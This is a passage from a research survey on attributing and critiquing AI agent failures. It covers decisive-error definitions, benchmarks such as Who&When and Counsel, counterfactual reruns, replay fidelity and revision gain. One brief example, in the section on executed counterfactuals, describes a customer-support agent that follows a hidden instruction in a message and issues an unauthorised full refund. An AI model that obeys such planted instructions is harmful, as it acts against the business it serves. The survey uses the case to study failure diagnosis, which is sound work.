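The full definition restricts the imagined change, because otherwise almost anything would count as a cause. Roughly, the error must still produce the failure after the change. The repeated list meets this condition because the test also fails with the right number of lists.

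Halpern later revised the definition so that a rater may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under the revised definition, the two errors together are a cause, and each alone is only part of it. The choice of definition affects how much credit a critique should get for naming just one error. Partial credit seems more practical for critics, since an actor that repairs only one error still fails.

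### The decisive error and its symptoms

An agent's run can contain many errors, some of which are consequences of others. Researchers usually ask for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used this idea to label Who&When, a collection of failed runs by systems in which several language-model agents work together. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run after someone replaces the action at step $t$ with a correct one, the decisive error is

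$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds} \,\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also adjust the actions that follow the correction, which matters when a run contains several errors. If two errors are each enough to make the run fail, correcting the first one and all later actions rescues the run, so the definition picks the first error. But a harmless early mistake could also count as decisive, because the run succeeds once everything after it is right. If the agent instead continues by itself after the correction, it may make the second error again, and the run would still fail.

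The decisive error is often less conspicuous than its consequences. In one run from Who&When, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the later steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. A slightly wrong search term can also lead to repeated error messages and retries. A critic that looks for the worst step will probably choose the last retry, although the agent may have had no good options left by then.

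Their remedy is to pass suspicion back to earlier steps. The method gives each step $i$ its own error score $S_i$ and then adds a share of the scores of later steps that depend on it:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each depends on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The method estimates dependence from how strongly a language model attends to the earlier step when it processes the later one. Suppose the wrong click has a score of 2 and each retry that depends on it has a score of 5. With $\gamma = 1$, the click's score rises to 7, while the last retry's score stays at 5 because no steps come after it.

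With a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, the method found the labelled step in 48% of Who&When's automatically generated runs and 34% of the hand-crafted ones. The best competing method with the same model reached 40% and 22%. Some of that lead may come from how the method scores individual steps rather than from the backward pass.

The decisive step also has more than one reasonable definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent overlooks it at step 5. Correcting either step would save the run. Under Zhang's definition, step 3 is decisive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. A critique that names step 3 would therefore be right under Zhang's definition and wrong under theirs, even though there is no disagreement about what happened.

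### Counsel

Critics can find the step that contains an error and still explain the error badly. Pisupati and colleagues built the Counsel dataset to measure how often this happens. Two agents, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B, handled simulated customer-support requests for a shop, and Qwen3-235B also worked on a set of data-science tasks. Three critics then reviewed the runs: GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, the same model with low effort, and Qwen3-235B. Each critic wrote a short critique of every step and decided whether the step contained an error.

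Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed the flagged steps in 225 runs. A customer-support run took them about 20 minutes and a data-science run about 30. They gave every critique one of three labels:

- "Spot on": the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- Correct location but poor reasoning: the step contains an error, but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
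- "Should not have flagged": the step doesn't contain an error.

Pisupati and colleagues considered a label for good reasoning about the wrong step but left it out. They decided it wouldn't be meaningful, because a critique of a step without an error explains something that doesn't exist. That makes sense for a critic that judges one step at a time. But a critique of a whole run could correctly explain that the browser is on the wrong page and then blame the last retry instead of the click at step 12. Under these labels it would count only as a false alarm, although a developer who read it would be close to finding the error.

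Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest critic agreed with the raters on about 88% of locations and 65% of explanations. The second figure is the share of all flagged steps with the label "spot on", so about a quarter of the correctly placed critiques had a poor explanation. Adding up the labels for each critic across all the tasks gives slightly lower numbers:

| Critic | Spot on | Poor reasoning | Should not have flagged | Right location | Right location and reason |
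|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 | 87% | 60% |

More reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS considerably, mostly by reducing false alarms. The critics are open models that were already well behind the best ones when the dataset came out in 2026, so the gap between how often they locate an error and how often they give the right reason for it is more informative than the percentages themselves.

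The raters saw the whole run, including later steps and the critiques of them, while a critic saw only what the agent had seen up to the step it was critiquing. In one data-science run, for example, a critic objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step, and the rater rejected the critique. Some of the critics' mistakes may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement. Pisupati and colleagues limited what the critics saw because a critic that supervises an agent while it works can't see later steps either.

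A "spot on" critique doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure. The researchers told the critics to flag any error, including repeated or unnecessary actions, and a run didn't have to fail to be in the dataset. If an agent looks up the same order twice and then completes the task, a critique of the second lookup can be spot on. Counsel therefore covers an error's location and the reason for flagging it, but not whether the attempt would have succeeded without the error.

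The dataset also measures precision but not recall, because the raters labelled only steps that a critic had flagged. To measure recall, they would have had to search all the other steps for errors, which is much more work.

We can still compare the critics' recall because they examined the same runs. On the data-science tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort had 33 spot-on critiques and Qwen3 had 19, so GPT-OSS's recall was 74% higher. Their absolute recall is unknown because the total number of errors in the runs is unknown. If there were 50, the two critics found 66% and 38% of them, but if there were 200, they found 17% and 10%. Over the whole dataset, Qwen3 has slightly better precision than GPT-OSS with high effort, so a rater who saw only precision would not know that Qwen3 found far fewer errors.

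### How people label decisive errors

Who&When is harder to label than Counsel because annotators have to choose the one step that decided the outcome. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of the runs, 126 come from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones, whose runs are much longer. Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds, which took about 84 hours. They worked separately at first, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They were uncertain about 15 to 30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%.

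Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined some of these labels after language models predicted them poorly. Once the researchers numbered the steps in the prompt and reminded the model of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-crafted runs rose from 6% to 24% when it also had the correct answer to the task. They then reviewed 29 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and other tools, and found the labels of 14 uncertain.

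In 9 of the 14 cases, the system had attempted the task several times. In one run it tried four plans, first looking for a web page by scrolling and then by using a calendar. Each plan failed for a different reason, so there is no obvious way to choose one step for the whole run.

In 5 cases the agents had failed to coordinate. During the second plan of the same run, the agent in charge told another to click on a button that didn't exist. The other agent could have reported the problem but clicked on something unrelated instead, so blaming only one of them would be arbitrary. In 7 cases, some of which overlap with the others, Ma and colleagues found no clear error in the step the experts had chosen.

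Models did much better on the runs with clear labels:

| Model | 14 uncertain runs | 15 clear runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

GPT-5 averages about 31% over all 29 runs, but its scores on the clear and uncertain runs differ greatly. A stronger model doing better on the clear runs and worse on the uncertain ones is what we would expect if many of the uncertain labels are arbitrary. But each run changes a group's score by about seven percentage points, so the scores are imprecise, and the clear runs may simply be easier. Ma and colleagues also began by comparing the labels with the models' answers, which could have made them more likely to doubt a label that a model had contradicted.

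Another source of doubt is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. An agent that gives a strange answer may have misunderstood a good instruction or followed a bad one, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the instruction. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the decisive error from the outputs alone.

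The researchers collected 220 failed runs with the full inputs and a description of each system. One automated method found the labelled step in 30% of these runs, but in only 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and descriptions. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Human raters without this information might lose less accuracy than a model does, but they would lack the same evidence.

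*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking for a single step is the wrong approach because one run can have several valid explanations. Three experts working independently marked every step that led to failure in 289 runs, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. They were not asked to agree. In up to about 60% of cases, they differed about which steps had caused the failure.

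Experts may disagree about which step was a mistake because they expect the agent to work in different ways. In one example from the study, an analyst expects the agent to search the web first and counts starting with code as a mistake. Another accepts either approach and blames a later step. The researchers keep all the answers and rank the steps by how many experts chose them, so that developers can start with the least controversial ones.

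When the experts disagree, some of them may be wrong. Whether a run would have succeeded with a different action is a factual question, even if nobody has checked the answer. A step that only one expert marked could be a valid alternative explanation, that expert's mistake, or an error that the other two overlooked. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective, so the three may also have understood "failure-inducing" differently.

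These problems make it hard to interpret the scores of recent models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The five commercial models found the labelled step in 43 to 52% of the automatically generated runs and 25 to 39% of the hand-crafted ones. Opus 5 found the labelled agent in 82% of the hand-crafted runs but the labelled step in only 36%. A perfect critic would presumably contradict some of the labels, so we don't know what it would score.

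### Labels from planted errors

Human labels are also scarce. Two other collections that *CatchBench* (2026) lists, AgentErrorBench and CUAErrorBench, have 200 and 204 labelled failures, about as many as Who&When. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) produced 12,326 failed runs without human labelling. Their program replays a successful run exactly up to a certain step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue, so the label is the step where the error was inserted. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure.

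This gives much better evidence of but-for dependence than an expert's reading of a log, because there is a successful version of the same run to compare with. But it doesn't always produce a single answer. *DeFA* (2026) mentions that the official scoring accepts several answers for some runs.

Planted errors can also be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier to find them from the reasoning at each step, without comparing steps. It picked the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. GPT-4.1, without such training, picked it in 59% of runs from one of these systems, an agent that plays text games.

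The text-game runs had an even simpler clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time, so a critic could score almost perfectly on these runs without understanding why any of them failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out all single-agent runs because performance on them was already close to the maximum.

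Natural failures don't have such traces. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs without planted errors, many on long programming tasks, and labels each with the responsible agent and a written description of the cause. But someone has to work out the cause of a natural failure, so these labels can have the same difficulties as Who&When's.

### Feeling that an explanation is good

Studies of game-playing agents have measured both whether people find an explanation satisfying and whether they have understood the cause, although understanding is harder to measure.

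Madumal and colleagues showed 120 people clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. A quarter of the people got no explanations. Another quarter got simple ones, which said that an action was likely to increase some quantity in the game. The rest got one of two kinds of causal explanation, which connected the action to the agent's goal. For example, when someone asked why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks, the causal explanation was that it needed more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

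The participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Simple | 9.0 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.2 |
| Causal | 10.9 |

People without explanations scored little better than the 8 points someone would have got by answering "I don't know" every time. The averages hardly changed when "I don't know" earned no points. Under that scoring, people with the standard causal explanations predicted about 68% of the actions correctly, compared with 53% for people without explanations.

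The participants' own ratings were less clear. They rated the causal explanations higher than the simple ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. But although people had become better at predicting the agent, ratings of how well they understood it differed by only 0.4 points on a five-point scale between the two groups, which could easily be chance. Trust did not differ significantly either. With 30 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference in perceived understanding.

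*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found a smaller benefit from causal explanations, in a later experiment with 90 people. In a similar battle scenario, causal explanations raised correct predictions from 38% to 53%. In a rescue mission and a building task that people shared with the agent, the gains were nine and four points, too small to rule out chance. A new type of explanation also mentioned the later action that the current one makes possible, for example that the agent trains soldiers so that it can attack. This raised the figure in the battle scenario to 60%.

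*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether 70 people could find out why an agent failed, rather than predict its next move. The agent tried to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava in a simple game world, after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that these changes confused it. Participants chose the object and what had happened to it from two lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

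Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failed attempt. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do the right thing. This group identified the true cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the other group. The results varied a lot between scenarios:

| What the researchers changed | With the extra pictures | Without |
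|---|---|---|
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27% | 3% |

The last scenario may have been so hard because the recipe didn't need the missing object, so people had little reason to suspect it. A human rater could reject a correct critique for the same reason, if the agent failed because of something that wouldn't have hindered a person.

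On average, the people who saw the extra pictures understood more, and they were also more satisfied, trusted the system more and found the task less demanding. These averages don't show whether the most satisfied people were also the ones who found the right cause. Neither Singh's team nor Madumal's tested convincing but false explanations, which would be the hardest case for anyone who rates a critic by how persuasive it is.

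## Testing a causal claim by changing a step and running again

A log records a single run. It may show that an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and later failed, but not what would have happened after the right click. The site might not have had the information the agent needed, or the agent might have misread it. To test whether the wrong click caused the failure, someone has to return the agent to step 12, change the click and let it continue.

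An error can be common in failed runs without causing the failures, so reading more logs doesn't establish what caused them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) mentions a catalogue of agent failures in which one type, failed verification, also appears frequently in successful runs.

The most visible error can also mislead a reader about the cause. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the harm, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

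### Comparing two sets of reruns

The test starts by restoring the exact situation before step $k$. In one set of reruns, a corrected action $a'$ replaces the agent's original action $a_k$. In the other set, the agent's original action stays. The agent then continues by itself to the end, and the effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{success} \mid do(a')) - P(\text{success} \mid do(a_k))$$

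The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter sets the action instead of letting the agent choose it.

Suppose 13 of 20 reruns succeed with the right link and 4 of 20 with the wrong one. The estimated effect is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20}} \approx 0.14,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 72 points. The click very probably mattered, but it's unclear how much. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reruns.

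Testing every step of a 66-step run this way would take 2,640 reruns, with two sets of 20 for each step. A critic that names one step and one correction reduces this to 40, so critiques and reruns complement each other.

The second set of reruns is needed as a control, even though the original run has already failed, because agents sometimes recover by themselves. Without it, a critic would get credit for those recoveries. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured such recoveries in a simulated back office, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They selected 62 failures in which the agent had failed the same task repeatedly and seldom recovered when restarted at an early point. Even so, when they restarted these runs at a random step with the original action, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

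Thirteen models read the failed runs and each proposed one replacement action per run. Canale and Soulis tested each proposal with five reruns and compared the results with five reruns of the original action at the same step. Grok 4.7's proposals raised the success rate the most, by an average of 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but no model was clearly better than any other after correction for the number of comparisons. No model proposed an action that worked for five of the failed runs.

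In one 44-step run, the agent refunded several late orders and then sent the customer an email that failed the automatic check. These are some of the proposed corrections:

| Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up one order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 points |
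| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 points |

The last correction made things worse, though a reader of the log might have found it plausible. With only five reruns in each set, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Averages over 62 failures are more reliable than the score of any single critique. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, its average score changed by less than 4 points, but its scores on individual failures changed by an average of 21 points.

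The third column also shows why the control has to use the same step. After the original refund at step 42, the agent still has to write the email and may write a better one, which it can no longer do after the original email at step 43.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, makes use of such second chances. It doesn't need a proposed correction, because it lets the agent decide again at each step and observes how often the result changes. It represents a run as

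$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_n, o_n), y],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation, $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the result the tool returns, and $y$ is a score for the outcome. The agent chooses each action at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything it has seen so far. This makes the run a structural causal model, a description of how each variable depends on earlier ones, which also says what happens when someone changes one of them.

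A developer can make five kinds of change: have the agent choose again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. To find the cause of a failure, the method has the agent choose again at step $k$, with the same model and earlier steps. It then runs the agent to the end many times and compares the failure rate with the observed failure.

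But rerunning the agent from a changed step also gives it a new chance at every later step. Suppose the refund agent issues the wrong refund 60% of the time when it decides again. Redoing the decision then lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Redoing the harmless order lookup has the same effect, because the agent has to make the decision again afterwards. If we looked only at the size of the effect, we would blame both steps equally.

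Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. In the example this is the decision, since redoing the tool call or the confirmation changes nothing. (A comparison with a control at the same step avoids the problem differently. The agent gets the same later chances in both sets of reruns, so replacing one harmless lookup with another has no effect.)

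The rule's result depends on the number of reruns, because with too few, a small effect at a later step may go undetected. The choice of rule also affects which agent is held responsible. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, which often catches such errors, misses this one, the rule selects the second agent's step. Defining the decisive error as the earliest one would select the first agent's step instead.

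Looking at one step at a time doesn't work when a failure requires two errors together. Shah tested this with an artificial model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The results imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. Redoing both steps therefore gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The rate is 30% if one step keeps its original error and the other is redone, and 100% if both steps keep their errors.

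How much the first error contributes depends on whether the second is already there. Restoring the first error raises the failure rate by 21 points if the second step is redone, and by 70 points if the second error is in place. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the contribution over all orders in which the errors could be added:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

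Each of the two errors accounts for half of the 91-point rise. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

The same rule can handle the list function with two bugs, in which either bug alone makes the test fail. Whichever bug is added first raises the failure rate from 0 to 100%, and the second changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each bug half the blame, so a critique that names one of the bugs would earn half the credit.

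Shapley values take a lot of computation because even ten steps have 1,024 combinations. Shah's program therefore samples random orders until it reaches a set limit. More importantly, Shah tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial models with known causes. Those tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds causes in long runs by real agents.

### Editing a message or a plan

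Ma and colleagues used their system DoVer to test critiques of real failures, mostly on web research tasks. An agent system often makes several attempts within one run, so DoVer first splits the run wherever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and why. It then rewrites the plan or the lead agent's instruction at that step. DoVer keeps everything before the edit and reruns the rest three times.

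The researchers count a guess as validated if at least two reruns succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the edit at least twice but get hardly any further, and as partly validated if they make progress. All other results are inconclusive.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
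| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

On a fourth set, school mathematics problems with a different agent system, 49% of reruns succeeded.

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file. DoVer added an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the reruns failed as before. In an inconclusive case, DoVer added an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. The researchers later added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

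A refuted guess can still be partly right, if the run contains a second error that is enough to make it fail.

A validated guess can be wrong too, because these success rates aren't compared with those from reruns of the unedited message. If an agent recovered without help 28% of the time, an edit that did nothing would still succeed in at least two of three reruns about 19% of the time. Recovery was probably rarer than that here. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that critique the final answer after the run ends, and neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. But DoVer had about twelve reruns per task, so the comparison favours it.

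Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found a similar difference in 536 failures from three agent systems. They tried restarting the whole task with no advice, with the system's own reflection on its answer, or with comments from a separate critic. The best of these methods rescued 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. Making a single change at a suspicious step, while keeping the earlier steps, rescued 20.2%.

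Complete reruns are also poor evidence about causes because any part of the run can change. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, only 68% of them reproduced the original type of failure. Replaying the recorded steps before continuing raised this to 81%.

### Replay and human labels

Chen and colleagues made the 220 failures in their benchmark replayable, so that a method for finding the decisive step can test its guesses. The method they tried starts by reading the log, naming up to three suspected steps, and predicting what the agent should have done at each. It then replays the run, changes the input to the suspected step so that the agent avoids the error, and observes the next three steps.

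This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs. The share of correctly identified responsible agents rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small compared with those from recording the agents' full inputs.

Reruns may still be informative despite the small gain. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many tasks eventually failed even with a correction, and random differences build up over time. Their test therefore measures whether the agent behaves better over those three steps, not whether the run would have succeeded. They also scored the results against human labels, so a rerun that exposed a mistaken label would have counted as an error.

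Critics can rank differently on labels than on reruns, because a critic can find the right step and still propose a correction that doesn't work. Canale and Soulis also scored their 13 models by how often each chose the step that the other models chose most. GPT-6 Astra came first by this measure, with 87%, but eighth by actual repairs.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a more basic problem with labels: on the data they examined, always naming the last step, without reading the run, agreed with the label 67 to 96% of the time. They then checked 596 failed customer-service runs for any action that had made success impossible. After each step, their program tested whether the known correct actions could still produce the required database.

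Only 66 of the failures, or 11%, had such a point of no return. Always naming the last step was hardly better than guessing on these runs. In most of the other runs, the agent had stopped too early, so no single action had ruined the task. A critic that has to name a wrong action in every failed run will often have to pick one arbitrarily.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers shouldn't attribute a failure to an agent's history based on logs alone. A common explanation of this kind is that earlier mistakes in the conversation led to later ones. To test it, they would freeze the environment and the running program mid-run, change only the history the agent sees, and let the run continue.

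They describe four ways to change the history: correcting its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting harmless text of the same length, or inserting an error. In an earlier experiment they cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought. The wording was identical, so the supposed source must have made the difference.

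Their proposed standard has two parts:

1. A claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should come with reruns in which that thing is absent, replaced or attributed to another source. Alternatively, the claim can come from a method that researchers have validated on a representative set of such tests, with its uncertainty reported.
2. Researchers should measure how faithfully they can restore a run, by comparing an unedited restored run with the original. If the argument depends on individual runs, the two should match exactly. If it depends on success rates, the rates should agree within a margin set in advance.

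Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that neither DoVer nor Causal Agent Replay reports such a measurement. They demonstrate the risk in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

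But the final result was the same in every case, because the program that chose the actions kept retrying until it succeeded. The experiment shows that copies can agree and still be wrong, but not that this changes conclusions about why agents fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the larger experiment they propose.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, had similar trouble with AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They faithfully reproduced 42 of 71 failed runs with the recorded settings, and 68 when they reset the random number generator before every interaction. Most of the difference came from details in the printed output, and only four runs clearly differed in the final database.

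But matching results don't guarantee matching states. In one case, two restored runs matched on every check, including the database contents. Liu and Lu then sent both the same password-reset request. The replies were identical, but the runs stored different reset codes, so a later step that used the code could have gone differently.

These were simulations, which researchers can reset. A real agent may have sent an email, paid a bill or used a website that has since changed, and Shah's method excludes real tools with such side effects. Developers also can't always make commercial models repeat an answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched.

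### Lucky fixes and several good repairs

Trying more replacements makes a lucky success more likely. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three replacements for each step and holds the step responsible if any one of them leads to success. If an agent recovered by itself 28% of the time, at least one of three useless replacements would be followed by success 63% of the time.

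CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%, but it ran the corrected version only for the programming tasks. For the other three sets of tasks, which account for 354 of the repairs, it only predicted the outcome, so those repairs are still untested hypotheses.

More reruns protect against chance, but not against a correction that does the agent's work for it. In the refund example, the critics that changed step 43 wrote the email themselves, so the reruns show that a better email passes the check but not why the agent wrote a bad one. Canale and Soulis limit this kind of help by allowing one action and discarding or shortening free text, so that a critic can't give the agent a plan.

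Bonagiri and colleagues prefer the successful replacement that changes the fewest words. This favours local corrections over complete rewrites, but a small edit can still reveal the answer. Changing "the total is 41" to "the total is 42" replaces only one number but may skip the calculation the agent got wrong.

A failed run can also have several repairs that work. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can fix the run. They accept both repairs because an operator mainly wants to know what works, and they say that an effective repair need not identify the root cause. A developer who wants to prevent the next failure would probably learn more from the repair at step 5.

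### What human raters still have to judge

A rerun tests the change a critique recommends, but not the reason it gives. Canale and Soulis ask each critic for a short diagnosis, a step and a replacement, and the diagnosis doesn't affect the score. The critique that says `[[]] * n` makes lists read-only would therefore score as well as the accurate one, because both recommend the same working code, and a person would still have to notice that the explanation is false.

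Raters can sometimes also test the critic's stated reason. If the inner lists were read-only, adding a number to one of them would cause an error, but it doesn't. If a critic says that an agent issued the wrong refund because it hadn't read the policy, showing the agent the policy should help even if nobody corrects the amount. If the agent reads the policy and repeats the mistake, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete, even though correcting the refund would still fix the result.

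Raters also have to decide whether the correction is fair. The agent should have been able to choose it with the information it had at that step, and it shouldn't include work from later steps. For example, a critic that has read the whole log may be able to identify which of ten links leads to the answer. Clicking that link would make the run succeed, but the agent's choice could still have been reasonable.

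## Usefulness of critiques for revision and learning

A critique can be useful in at least four ways: a rater finds it helpful, it includes advice on what to do, it leads to a better revision, or an actor improves by training with it. These often occur together, but a researcher who has measured one can't assume the others.

### Four meanings of "useful"

A helpfulness rating records what a person thinks of a critique. Saunders and colleagues, for example, had raters mark each critique as valid and helpful or not. The raters didn't have to revise anything, so they were predicting whether the critique would help someone who did.

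A critique is constructive if it proposes a fix for the fault, which a rater can also judge from the text. For the list function, "`[[]] * n` repeats one list n times" is accurate but leaves the actor to work out the fix. "Multiply by n + 1" is a clear instruction, but following it makes the function worse.

Measuring revision gain requires an actor that revises its work, while measuring learning gain requires training the actor and then testing it on its own.

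### Revision gain and its control

Like a rerun, a revision needs a control, because an actor may improve its work on a second attempt whatever the critique says. In the control, the same actor revises the same work without a critique. If $S$ is the score, $y_c$ a revision made with critique $c$, and $y_\varnothing$ a revision made without one,

$$\text{revision gain} = \mathbb{E}[S(y_c)] - \mathbb{E}[S(y_\varnothing)].$$

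Kim and colleagues, who train critics for one particular actor, ran several such controls on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with a model as the judge. The actor was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its first drafts scored 72.33 on average. It then revised them under four conditions:

| What the actor received | Score after revision | Change from first draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
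| A generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The critique of its own text | 75.11 | +2.78 |

Without the controls, we would credit the critiques with 2.78 points. The actor gains 0.97 of these by revising without a critique, so the revision gain is 1.81 points. The generic critique control rules out the possibility that any request for changes would have worked as well, and the control with a critique of a different text rules out the possibility that the critiques' length and style explain the gain.

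The control makes more difference when the critic is weaker. With critiques from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that Kim and colleagues prompted but didn't train, the score rose by 1.49 points, but only about half a point of that is revision gain.

Writing a critique also takes computation, which the actor could have used for more attempts. A stricter control gives an actor without critiques the same total computation, for instance by letting it write several revisions and keep the best one.

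### Helpfulness ratings and better revisions

Raters in a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues found the study's best AI critic helpful more often than a model without special training in criticism, but less often than human critics. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

The researchers then asked whether the critiques improved revisions of summaries. With a single critique, the actor did not clearly do better than when it revised directly. But the model had also learned to predict the raters' answers, and this gave each critique a helpfulness score:

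$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

When the researchers sampled several critiques and passed on only the highest-scoring one, the revisions appeared to be better than direct revisions. Helpfulness ratings therefore seem to provide some information about how much a critique improves a revision.

However, the comparison gave critiques an advantage, because it allowed several critiques but only one direct revision. When the actor could also write eight direct revisions and keep the most promising one, the results looked at least as good as with critiques, and possibly better. The results were noisy, and the smallest models gained almost nothing from either method. Today's actors are far stronger, so the study is useful mainly for its controls.

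*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether better-rated critiques lead to better revisions. Two actors revised the same answers using feedback from three sources. GPT-4 rated the feedback from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human-edited reference, whose rating was fixed at 8.

GPT-4 also rated the revisions for five language tasks, including translation and summarisation. For mathematics and code, the researchers checked how many revisions were correct.

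| Actor | Source of feedback | Feedback rating, language tasks | Revision rating, language tasks | Correct revisions, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | Llama2-70B | 5.63 | 5.71 | 7.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | InternLM2-20B | 6.85 | 5.80 | 10.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | Human-edited | 8 | 7.48 | 50.5% |
| Llama2-70B | Llama2-70B | 5.63 | 5.54 | 5.3% |
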